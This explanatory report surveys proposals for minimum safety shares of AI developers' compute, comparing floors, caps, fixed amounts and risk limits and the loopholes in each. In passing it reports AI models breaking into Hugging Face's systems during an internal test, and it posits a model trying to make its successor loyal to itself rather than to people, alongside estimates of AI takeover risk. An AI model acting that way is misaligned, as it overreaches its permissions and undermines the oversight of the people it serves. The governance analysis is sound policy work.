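# Minimum safety shares for competing AI developers

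## What a minimum safety share is and why rivals would need one

A minimum safety share is the smallest fraction of an AI developer's research effort or computing power that must go to safety research. If it were 25 percent, a company would have to devote at least a quarter of the total to safety. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Research that makes AI systems more capable is capabilities research, whatever purpose the researchers give for it. As of December 2026, no known law, contract or industry agreement holds an AI developer to a minimum share, but there are proposals and a few voluntary pledges.

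Most of the proposals measure effort in compute, the computing power a company uses to train, run and experiment with AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A company would more likely keep its internal records in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

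*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research, and running models for paying customers, which the industry calls external inference. The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The company can meet a minimum safety share by shrinking either of the other two. To raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent, it could cut external inference from 45 to 25 percent and leave capabilities research alone, in which case new capabilities would arrive on the same dates as before. Or it could cut capabilities research from 50 to 30 percent, and they would arrive later.

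A floor therefore differs from pacing, though the two often appear together. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given capability level. A floor slows AI only to the extent that it takes compute from capabilities research. Some writers include reallocation in their definition of pacing. IFP, a Washington think tank, would have companies move compute and talent from risky automated research to wider deployment or safety work once that research crosses a danger threshold.

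### What changed when AI systems began doing research

When people did nearly all the research, a company told to triple its safety work would have had to hire specialists or retrain engineers, which takes months at best. Extra chips would have done little without someone to design experiments for them. Automated research, which AI systems carry out themselves, reduces this dependence on people. A company can use the same chips and model to work on a faster training method in the morning and a way of detecting deception in the afternoon. People still have to decide which safety questions deserve the compute, but requiring companies to use a share of their compute for safety now comes much closer to requiring a share of their research.

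The companies say this is already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists among the company's main goals building an automated AI researcher and using it to work on the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend).

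Compute does seem to move easily inside a company. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides between customers, internal use, research and building new models. OpenAI showed this in August 2026 by changing direction faster than any hiring round could have allowed. Its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and a coming model had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it shifted resources towards safety at the same time.

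A developer may not be able to shift all its computing capacity to new uses. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its leased or dedicated infrastructure could be poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. Some of the chips that serve a developer's customers also belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to switch them to research.

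### The collective problem

Even if AI companies can easily move compute to safety research and their leaders say they worry about the risks, they may still need a rule. The usual reason given is that a lab pays the full cost of its safety spending but gets only part of the benefit.

A company's safety work benefits others in two ways. First, rivals can use what it learns. Amodei (2026) relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expecting rivals to adopt technical safety advances once a company publishes them. Second, preventing harm protects outsiders even when the method stays secret. Hugging Face had no part in training the models that broke into its systems, but better safety work at OpenAI would have protected it.

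A lab that gives compute to safety bears the loss itself. According to Anthropic's filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded the capacity available, so an hour of chip time given to safety could have earned money or improved the next model. A lab that does this alone also risks falling behind a competitor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting in a personal capacity, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

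Statements like these deserve some suspicion, since the argument is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down. Still, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, who agree on the diagnosis even though they compete with one another. *Pacing the Frontier* predates OpenAI's August slowdown, but OpenAI has since reported that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. It said so in a post of November 30, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises.

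A common floor addresses the fear of losing ground. If every lab moves the same fraction of its compute to safety research, none falls behind another for doing so. This works only among the labs the floor covers, and a Chinese developer outside an American rule could keep all its compute on capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published several pacing plans, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to distill (train their own models on) and weaker algorithms to steal. That argument applies to a rival that copies, but much less to one that makes its own advances.

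Amodei offers a reason to think the problem is less severe than it looks. Amodei says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. Amodei calls this a race to the top and thinks people underestimate it, while granting that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The evidence is one executive's experience of hiring, but the mechanism is plausible, and labs have other private reasons to spend on safety, such as avoiding an embarrassing accident. The collective problem therefore implies too little safety research rather than none, and is less helpful for working out how much would be enough.

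### Numerator and base

An agreement on a 25 percent share settles very little until the parties also agree on the numerator and the base. The numerator is whatever counts as safety research. The base is the total from which the share is taken, such as all compute, research compute, or revenue.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. It comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a November proposal from the AI Futures Project that companies regularly publish breakdowns of their compute. The third column below was added for this report and calculated by division.

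| Use of compute | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 94% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 19% | |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds back into training | 2% | |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% | |
| Idle | 7% | |

The first two rows together make up research compute, which is 64 + 4 = 68 percent of the total. Non-capabilities research is 4 percent of all compute and about 6 percent (4/68) of research compute.

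The gap widens at the levels people propose. A 25 percent floor on all compute would require this company to devote another 21 points to safety. If the floor applied only to research compute, and total research stayed at 68 points, the floor would be 17 points and the company would need only 13 more. The difference is 8 points of the company's total compute, twice what it already uses for non-capabilities research.

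The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a second example, in which the company has moved compute out of capabilities research, mostly to customers. Capabilities research falls to 19 percent of all compute, and non-capabilities research rises to 11 percent. The company would meet a 25 percent floor measured on research compute, because non-capabilities research makes up 11/30 of it, or about 37 percent. If the same floor were measured on all compute, the company's 11 percent would be less than half of what was required.

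Each base also creates odd incentives. If the base is research compute, a company can raise its share without doing any more safety research. If the company in the table kept its 4 points of non-capabilities research and cut capabilities research from 64 points to 12, sending the rest to customers, it would reach exactly 25 percent. People who want slower progress might welcome this, but it would add nothing to safety knowledge. If the base is all compute, the company's safety obligation grows whenever its customer business does, even if its research does not.

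Whose chips count toward a company's total would also matter a good deal. Epoch AI found that when cloud partners sell Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all of the revenue, while OpenAI before 2026 did not pay for the compute and booked only 20 percent of the revenue from such sales. Two companies with identical services could therefore start from different totals.

The proposals calculate their percentages from different totals, so the percentages alone can't be used to rank them. The AI Futures Project's August plan would reserve 70 percent of all compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities, so safety would get at least 25/30 of research compute, or 83 percent. As Gan recounts, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to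 safety and ethical use, and OpenAI in 2023 pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to date.

The numerator depends just as much on definitions. Dean and Larsen define it narrowly, counting work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Researchers call that effect a capabilities spillover. A looser rule would count much of this mixed work as safety. However, "non-capabilities" covers more than "safety". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also exclude some narrow product development from the capabilities total.

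The company in the example also uses 4 percent of its compute for safeguard classifiers, which make the product safer but produce little new knowledge. Counting them as safety gives 8 percent of all compute, or about 11 percent (8/72) if the base is research plus classifiers. The same company could therefore report 4, 6, 8 or 11 percent without changing anything it does.

### Who would set the floor, and what it would have to survive

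Rival companies could agree on a floor among themselves without legislation. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in signing *Pacing the Frontier* that labs should start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other labs, and noted that any industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

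A government could instead impose the floor by law, which would bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made this a central proposal. Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles (risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI improving itself, and pacing), and a safety share is not among them. OpenAI's November post would have developers show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing agreed capability thresholds, which is a requirement on results rather than effort.

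Under pooled research, companies contribute money or compute to a common body that does the safety work for all of them. An inspector then only has to check that the contribution arrived, which is far easier than judging what a company's own researchers are doing. However, the common body may have less access to the most advanced models, because companies are reluctant to share them with outsiders. Companies could also combine pooled and in-house research. The AI Futures Project, for example, would let a company meet its legal minimum partly by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits.

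A minimum safety share has to pass three tests, whoever sets it. One is whether anybody can enforce it. An outsider needs to know how much compute a company has and how the company divides it, and today has to take the company's word for both. Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. The auditor confirms that the disclosed compute is used as the company claims and that the company has no undisclosed compute.

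Another test is whether a company could meet the floor by relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated work under the required category without changing what anyone does. The example company could reach 25 percent of all compute by relabelling only a third of its capabilities research as safety research (21 points out of 64), or 25 percent of research compute by relabelling only a fifth. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two kinds, so much of this relabelling might not be dishonest.

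The last test is whether the parties will keep to the floor after accepting it. Here the ease of moving compute is a disadvantage, because chips that a lab switched to safety research in a week can be switched back in a week. With automated research, the lab would not have to reassign employees who might object or tell someone. Yearly reports would leave plenty of time to switch the chips back between reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks.

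## The proposals for AI developers, 2023 to 2026

### A third of research budgets

The earliest prominent proposal set a minimum share of budgets rather than compute. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. The revision kept the one-third figure and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

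Bengio and colleagues described one third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. The comparison is loose, since capabilities could take the other two thirds, which is twice as much. They did not derive the figure from an estimate of how much safety research would be enough, so it makes more sense as a demand for a different order of magnitude of spending than as a calculated minimum.

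The call also lacks most of the terms a rule would need, including an inspector, a starting date and a capability level at which the obligation begins. A wide range of spending could count toward the target, because "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy as well as work on keeping control of AI systems. The target is a share of a budget, so a company could meet it by hiring people and buying no extra chips.

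Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England that month repeated the one-third figure as a minimum for leading developers. No developer appears to have adopted it. OpenAI's earlier pledge was for only a fifth, measured against a different total.

### The AI Futures Project's minimums

By August 2026 the discussion had moved to compute. The AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in the week after the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out. It called its proposals tentative and credited Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, with inspiring the safety floor.

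The plan's full minimums are 70 percent of all compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research or donations to safety nonprofits. The remaining 5 percent would have to cover all capabilities research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The example company described earlier, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, would have to cut more than nine tenths of that work.

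With numbers like these, the plan would mainly slow the development of capabilities. The group says the 70 percent minimum for customers would slow the frontier by itself, and that it combined the two minimums to balance feasibility with safety. The company would keep its revenue, and some of the compute it takes from capabilities would go to studying the risks. However, the minimums add up to 95 percent, which leaves very little slack. The example company has 7 percent of its compute idle, so it could not meet both minimums unless the rule excluded idle chips from the total.

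Companies would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute. This is meant to deter them from using it for capabilities research, since their rivals would get the results. They would also have to publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for permission to withhold more in a particular case. The auditor would see the full records and make sure that companies still published any advance in capabilities.

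The group would start the floor at about 5 percent rather than 25 percent, which it considers tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. It would raise the floor only after adjusting the publication rules until the compute produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress. It also recommends that the government and the companies run pilots at roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out those rules in practice.

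The plan assumes that the US federal government sets the minimums, although the group thinks state governments or an agreement among companies might be enough for parts of it. Auditors embedded in each company, with access like that of privileged employees, would check how it divides its compute. They would also have to monitor customer use, because a company could pass off capabilities research as customer service by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and send the data back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data kept from customers' use. The group thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might suffice to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh enough.

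The government would also measure how capable the leading models are and adjust the minimums accordingly. The group suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, and ideally including some private tests that companies cannot prepare for.

The full minimums would take effect at a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strong measures today would clearly do good and others think the effect would be neutral or slightly positive, but all favour starting a moderate pilot immediately. The group acknowledges that waiting for the milestone is risky, because the government might change its mind, or people might argue for so long about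 whether AI had reached the milestone that it passed more dangerous ones in the meantime.

The group also has doubts about the design. If companies must publish nearly everything, they may keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the research less informative about the models that matter. The group sees a version without compulsory publication as a competitive alternative. Auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its own models, and the floor would depend on the size of that gain. The group also expects a constant percentage to provide most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when time is less valuable. In August, its ideal was a ceiling on estimated risk, with compute shares as a step toward it.

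The plan has had more effect on other people's research than on policy. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used it as one starting point for the model described earlier. In the August plan, nearly all the extra compute for safety would come from capabilities research.

### From a floor to a cap

Three months later, the same group's main proposal replaced the minimum for safety research with a cap on capabilities work. Dean and Larsen use 15 percent of compute as their working figure for the cap and would let companies choose among other uses for the rest. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

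The cap depends on the verified disclosures described earlier. Companies would log every job on their chips, recording its GPU-hours, chip type and the person or account responsible. They would sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities, using AI classifiers and human reviewers, and convert usage on different chips into a common unit. Dean and Larsen propose that each public report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute each used, so that outsiders could see what a company was putting in that category.

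Companies could start by including the report in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen want it moved quickly to financial disclosures or somewhere else where misreporting carries real liability. They argue that with additional auditing, the error could stay at about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

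A floor under safety research and a cap on capabilities research are equivalent if both are shares of research compute and all research is either safety or capabilities. At least 25 percent for safety is then the same as at most 75 percent for capabilities. The two rules differ when the shares are of all compute, because a company also uses compute for customers and safeguards and leaves some idle. As in Gan's example, it could meet a 25 percent safety floor by taking compute only from customers, without reducing capabilities research. It could also meet a 15 percent capabilities cap by selling all the freed compute to customers and doing no safety research.

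The table applies both plans to the example company. Capabilities work here includes the 2 percent of compute that serves customers but also produces output that is used in training. The last column is Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that has shifted its compute, but not yet enough to meet a 15 percent cap.

| Use of compute | Example company | August plan | November plan | November illustration |
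| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities work | 66% | at most 5% | at most 15% | 20% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | at least 25% | no minimum | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | at least 70% | no minimum | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | no minimum | no minimum | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | no minimum | no minimum | 7% |

In the illustration, the company moves 46 points out of capabilities work. It gives 32 to customers, 7 to safeguards and 7 to non-capabilities research. A cap would have let it give customers all 46.

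The cap and the floor also treat research that helps both safety and capabilities differently. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities, so under their cap a safety project that also improves capabilities would compete with training runs for the same 15 percent. A company would have a reason to drop the project or play down its effect on capabilities. Under the August floor, the same project would count toward the 25 percent as long as the company published it.

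The cap is easier to audit in one respect. Auditors have to establish that compute did not advance capabilities, but nobody has to decide whether a project is really safety research or whether it is any good. A company that wants an easy audit can use more of its compute to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Amodei is the best-placed sceptic. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, rejects a closely related approach, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling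 case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover's essay appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog, which suggests how far the group's emphasis had shifted since August.

### Proposals that wait for a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would let companies divide their compute as they like until their research becomes dangerous. Its version of pacing would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds through careful analysis. Incentives would move compute and talent to wider deployment or safety research only after these steps. IFP counts strengthening society's defences as safety research, along with improving the models.

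This definition of pacing does not specify a percentage. IFP leaves open how the freed resources would best be used and whether the US government should try to influence that use. As with the November cap, a company could comply by serving more customers and learn nothing new about safety. IFP might not count that as a failure, because wider use of existing AI is one of its aims. IFP also says that a "paced" form of automated research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

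With a threshold, companies avoid the cost of a floor they may never need, but someone has to set the threshold and build a way to check it before the danger arrives. IFP would give part of that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. The AI Futures Project argues for early pilots out of a similar worry about being unprepared.

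One proposal sets both a share and an exact capability threshold. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from November, proposes that companies commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time AI scores 205 on the Epoch index, with the share rising as capabilities increase further. The post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169.

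The 25 percent comes from nuclear power. ptd cites sources suggesting that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, as a lower bound, and takes the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from what is arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model at the time of the hack. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. On that assumption, AI would become capable of Chernobyl-sized damage at a score between

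169 + 5 × log₂(700/6) ≈ 203 and 169 + 5 × log₂(700/3) ≈ 208.

Neither number is well supported. A nuclear plant's safety costs pay mostly for building safeguards that engineers already understand, such as containment structures and backup cooling, whereas a safety floor would pay largely for finding safeguards that do not exist yet. The cost of a containment building therefore does not show how much funding that search needs. The share of the nuclear industry's research spending that went to safety would be a closer comparison. The trigger's 5-point rule comes from an older relationship between the index and the length of task that AI can complete. That relationship measures ability, and ptd admits that using it for danger is "heavily simplified and inaccurate".

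The trigger also comes late. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work comes at about 210 points, which by ptd's rule is only one doubling after the trigger. ptd concedes that 25 percent at that stage looks like "a bad joke" beside the AI Futures Project's demands, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent. The post attracted almost no discussion, so whether companies would accept it remains a guess.

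### Calls for pacing that name no share

The texts with the most powerful supporters have been the least specific. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employees' statement, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It asks for the means to slow development, but does not set a minimum share of compute for safety, define the total from which that share would be calculated, or specify what would trigger the requirement.

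More than 1,300 people had signed the statement by the time IFP assessed it. IFP broke it into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim and judged that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It also criticized the statement for offering no specific justification for any of the claims and for making a request that could cover many different policies.

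Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the same complaint about the whole debate. As long as nobody knows what pacing would mean, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters will promise benefits that never come. Leicht adds that favouring pacing is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. A compute share at least gives the two sides a definite mechanism to argue over.

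In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps sets a minimum safety share. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no figure.

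The omission matters because Amodei's case for slowing down depends on companies spending the extra time on alignment. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Evaluators could report whether a company was using the time this way, but none of the three steps sets a minimum amount of safety research.

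Support came quickly. Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the employees' statement, quotes a reply in which Altman agreed on the need to pace and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Any floor that the leading companies wrote for themselves would raise the same suspicion, since a rule that slows every company can also protect the leader's position.

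Anthropic took action alongside the November essay, including a training delay that Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The essay's most concrete new idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a similar lag of about nine months as an alternative to its compute minimums.

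A waiting period gives safety research a temporary advantage rather than a minimum share. During those 14 days, Anthropic could use its newest model to study alignment or serve customers, but not for capabilities research. The company would not have to use the model for safety, however, and could continue capabilities research with older models. Like a floor or a cap, the rule also depends on classifying which work counts as capabilities research.

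Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scathingly compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" as a model for the industry, but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress wrote the law that way, a state might be able to require a minimum safety share even if the federal law did not.

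## Percentages, fixed amounts and required results compared

Most of the proposals that name a number set a share of effort, such as 25 percent of compute. A government could instead set an absolute amount, such as a number of GPU-hours a year, or require a result, such as a risk of catastrophe below some limit, without specifying effort. Voluntary promises can take the same forms. Deutscher (2026) gives an example of a fixed amount in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reporting that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team.

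### What growth does to each rule

Suppose a large lab has 100 units of compute at the start of a year and 400 at the end. A 25 percent floor on all compute would require it to devote 25 units to safety research at the start and 100 at the end. A fixed minimum of 25 units would require a quarter of its compute at the start and about 6 percent at the end. The table adds a small lab with a tenth of the compute and the same growth.

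| Rule | Large lab, start (100 units) | Large lab, end (400 units) | Small lab, start (10 units) | Small lab, end (40 units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent floor | 25 units | 100 units | 2.5 units | 10 units |
| Fixed minimum | 25 units | 25 units | 25 units | 25 units |
| Fixed minimum as a share of the lab's compute | 25% | 6% | 250% | 63% |

At the start, the small lab could not meet the fixed minimum even if it did nothing but safety research. Lowering the minimum to 2.5 units would let it comply, but the large lab would then owe only 2.5 percent of its compute at the start and 0.6 percent at the end. A percentage avoids this problem, though it does not burden the two labs equally. The large lab could run a whole research programme with 100 units, while 2.5 units might not be enough for one experiment on a frontier-sized model. Exempting each lab's first 20 units would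 help. If each lab owed 25 percent of the rest, the small lab would owe nothing at the start and 5 units at the end, and the large lab would owe 20 and then 95.

A required result would burden any lab that builds dangerous models, whatever its size. The small lab would have no obligations while its models stayed weak. If it built a dangerous one, it would need much the same evidence of safety as the large lab, with a tenth of the compute to produce it.

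Fourfold growth in a year is somewhat faster than forecasters assume. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a projection of about 180 percent growth a year, which would take the large lab from 100 units to 280. The fixed minimum would then fall to 9 percent of the lab's compute after a year and 6 percent after about 16 months.

The falling percentage overstates how far safety research would drop behind. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the large lab quadrupled its capabilities compute and kept the same labour, capabilities research would go about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). Safety research on a fixed 25 units would stay at its old speed. Assuming the same formula describes both kinds of research, the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research would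 fall by a factor of about two rather than four.

A fixed amount written into a statute would also go out of date quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises a bill called the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical decisions to outside experts, arguing that criteria that suit today's models will soon be wrong or irrelevant. Percentages go out of date more slowly, although the right percentage could change too.

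As a company grows, a fixed cap on capabilities research becomes tighter, whereas a fixed floor becomes looser. One of Westover's suggested stopgaps would limit a company's spending on AI research compute to 10 percent of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. If the large lab had 100 units then, and prices did not change, it could never use more than 10 units for this research, which would be 2.5 percent of its compute once it had 400 units. A cap of 15 percent of current compute, like the AI Futures Project's, would let the same lab go from 15 units to 60.

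### Moving the base

A company can lower the amount of safety research that a percentage floor requires by reducing its total compute, which would not work with a fixed amount. Suppose the large lab, now at 400 units, does 50 units of safety research, half of what a 25 percent floor requires. If it transfers 200 units of capabilities research to an affiliate that the rule does not cover, its own total falls to 200 units and its 50 units of safety research meet the floor, even though the same chips run the same experiments as before.

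Moving capabilities research to another company to shrink the base is worse than cutting the research, which at least slows AI down. A rule could prevent the transfer by counting all compute under common ownership, but that would not cover an independent firm working under contract. Outside compute and misclassified capabilities work are among the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because a company can use either without explicit deception. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each compute report whether they are doing either.

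Idle chips and chip conversions are smaller loopholes. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use as idle. If a 25 percent floor excluded idle chips from the base, every 4 units a company reported as idle would reduce its obligation by 1 unit. A company could also run its safety research on old chips and claim a generous rate for converting them into standard units. This is a reason to require companies to publish their conversion rates, as Dean and Larsen propose.

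A developer's safety share also depends on the period over which it is measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A lab's share for one week could look high because no large training run was under way. A rule could require a report every two weeks and still judge the share over a year.

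Under a percentage floor, auditors have to check a company's total compute as well as how the company divides it. Lifland makes the same point about nearly every pacing proposal, since a company could do whatever a rule forbids on chips the auditors don't know about. With a percentage floor, hiding chips would also lower the amount of safety research the company has to do. A fixed minimum removes that motive, and auditors could enforce it by checking only the safety research.

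### How a limit on risk would work

The most detailed proposal for a required result is a maximum risk threshold, which the AI Futures Project described in August as its best guess at the ideal regime. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access at each company. The assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a specific future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company above the threshold would have to reduce its risk, by slowing down or by any other effective means.

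The group illustrated this with a limit of about 1 percent a month for each company. It supposed that three companies were racing, that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, and that a full-speed race would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The rule was supposed to bring that down to around 40 percent. Three companies running for 18 months make 54 company-months, and if each month carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is

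1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 percent.

The group acknowledges that this is enormously high, and notes that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Regulators would also have to lower a monthly limit as development slowed. If companies took 36 months instead of 18, and each used its full allowance, the total risk would rise to 1 − 0.99^108, or about 66 percent.

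A limit on risk can prompt actions that a compute share cannot. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one rather than to people. A risk limit would probably require the company to withdraw the model until it had a remedy, whereas a 25 percent floor would require the same share of compute for safety as before. The AI Futures Project adds that a risk limit would give companies a reason to adopt AI designs that were safer but ten times less efficient, because those designs would lower their assessed risk.

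### The dispute over required results

Safety-case-based pacing, which Westover rejected in November, resembles the August risk limit. A safety case is an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found a company's argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it addressed their concerns.

The group's view has changed less than it seems. It had already warned in the August post that a risk limit would take more preparation than a compute share and might be hard to carry out competently. Westover mostly objects to relying on safety cases now, and calls in the same essay for developing a science of risk assessment.

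But some objections would hold even if auditors made no mistakes. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company that is about to build a dangerous model also has methods worth stealing, and blocking deployment does not protect those methods. These objections are strongest against rules that only block deployment. The August version would have rated the company's whole operation, so assessors could have considered theft, although the group doubted that they would account for it properly.

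By contrast, Amodei would have the government block models whose safety has not kept up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as his November essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose idea inspired the August safety floor, now prefers blocking the internal use of new models to reallocating compute. It says he mostly discusses this as part of a regime based on risk assessment.

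Amodei has not published an argument against a safety share, but his September essay implies one. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. A floor that a company met with compute taken from customers would not slow capabilities.

#### Measurability

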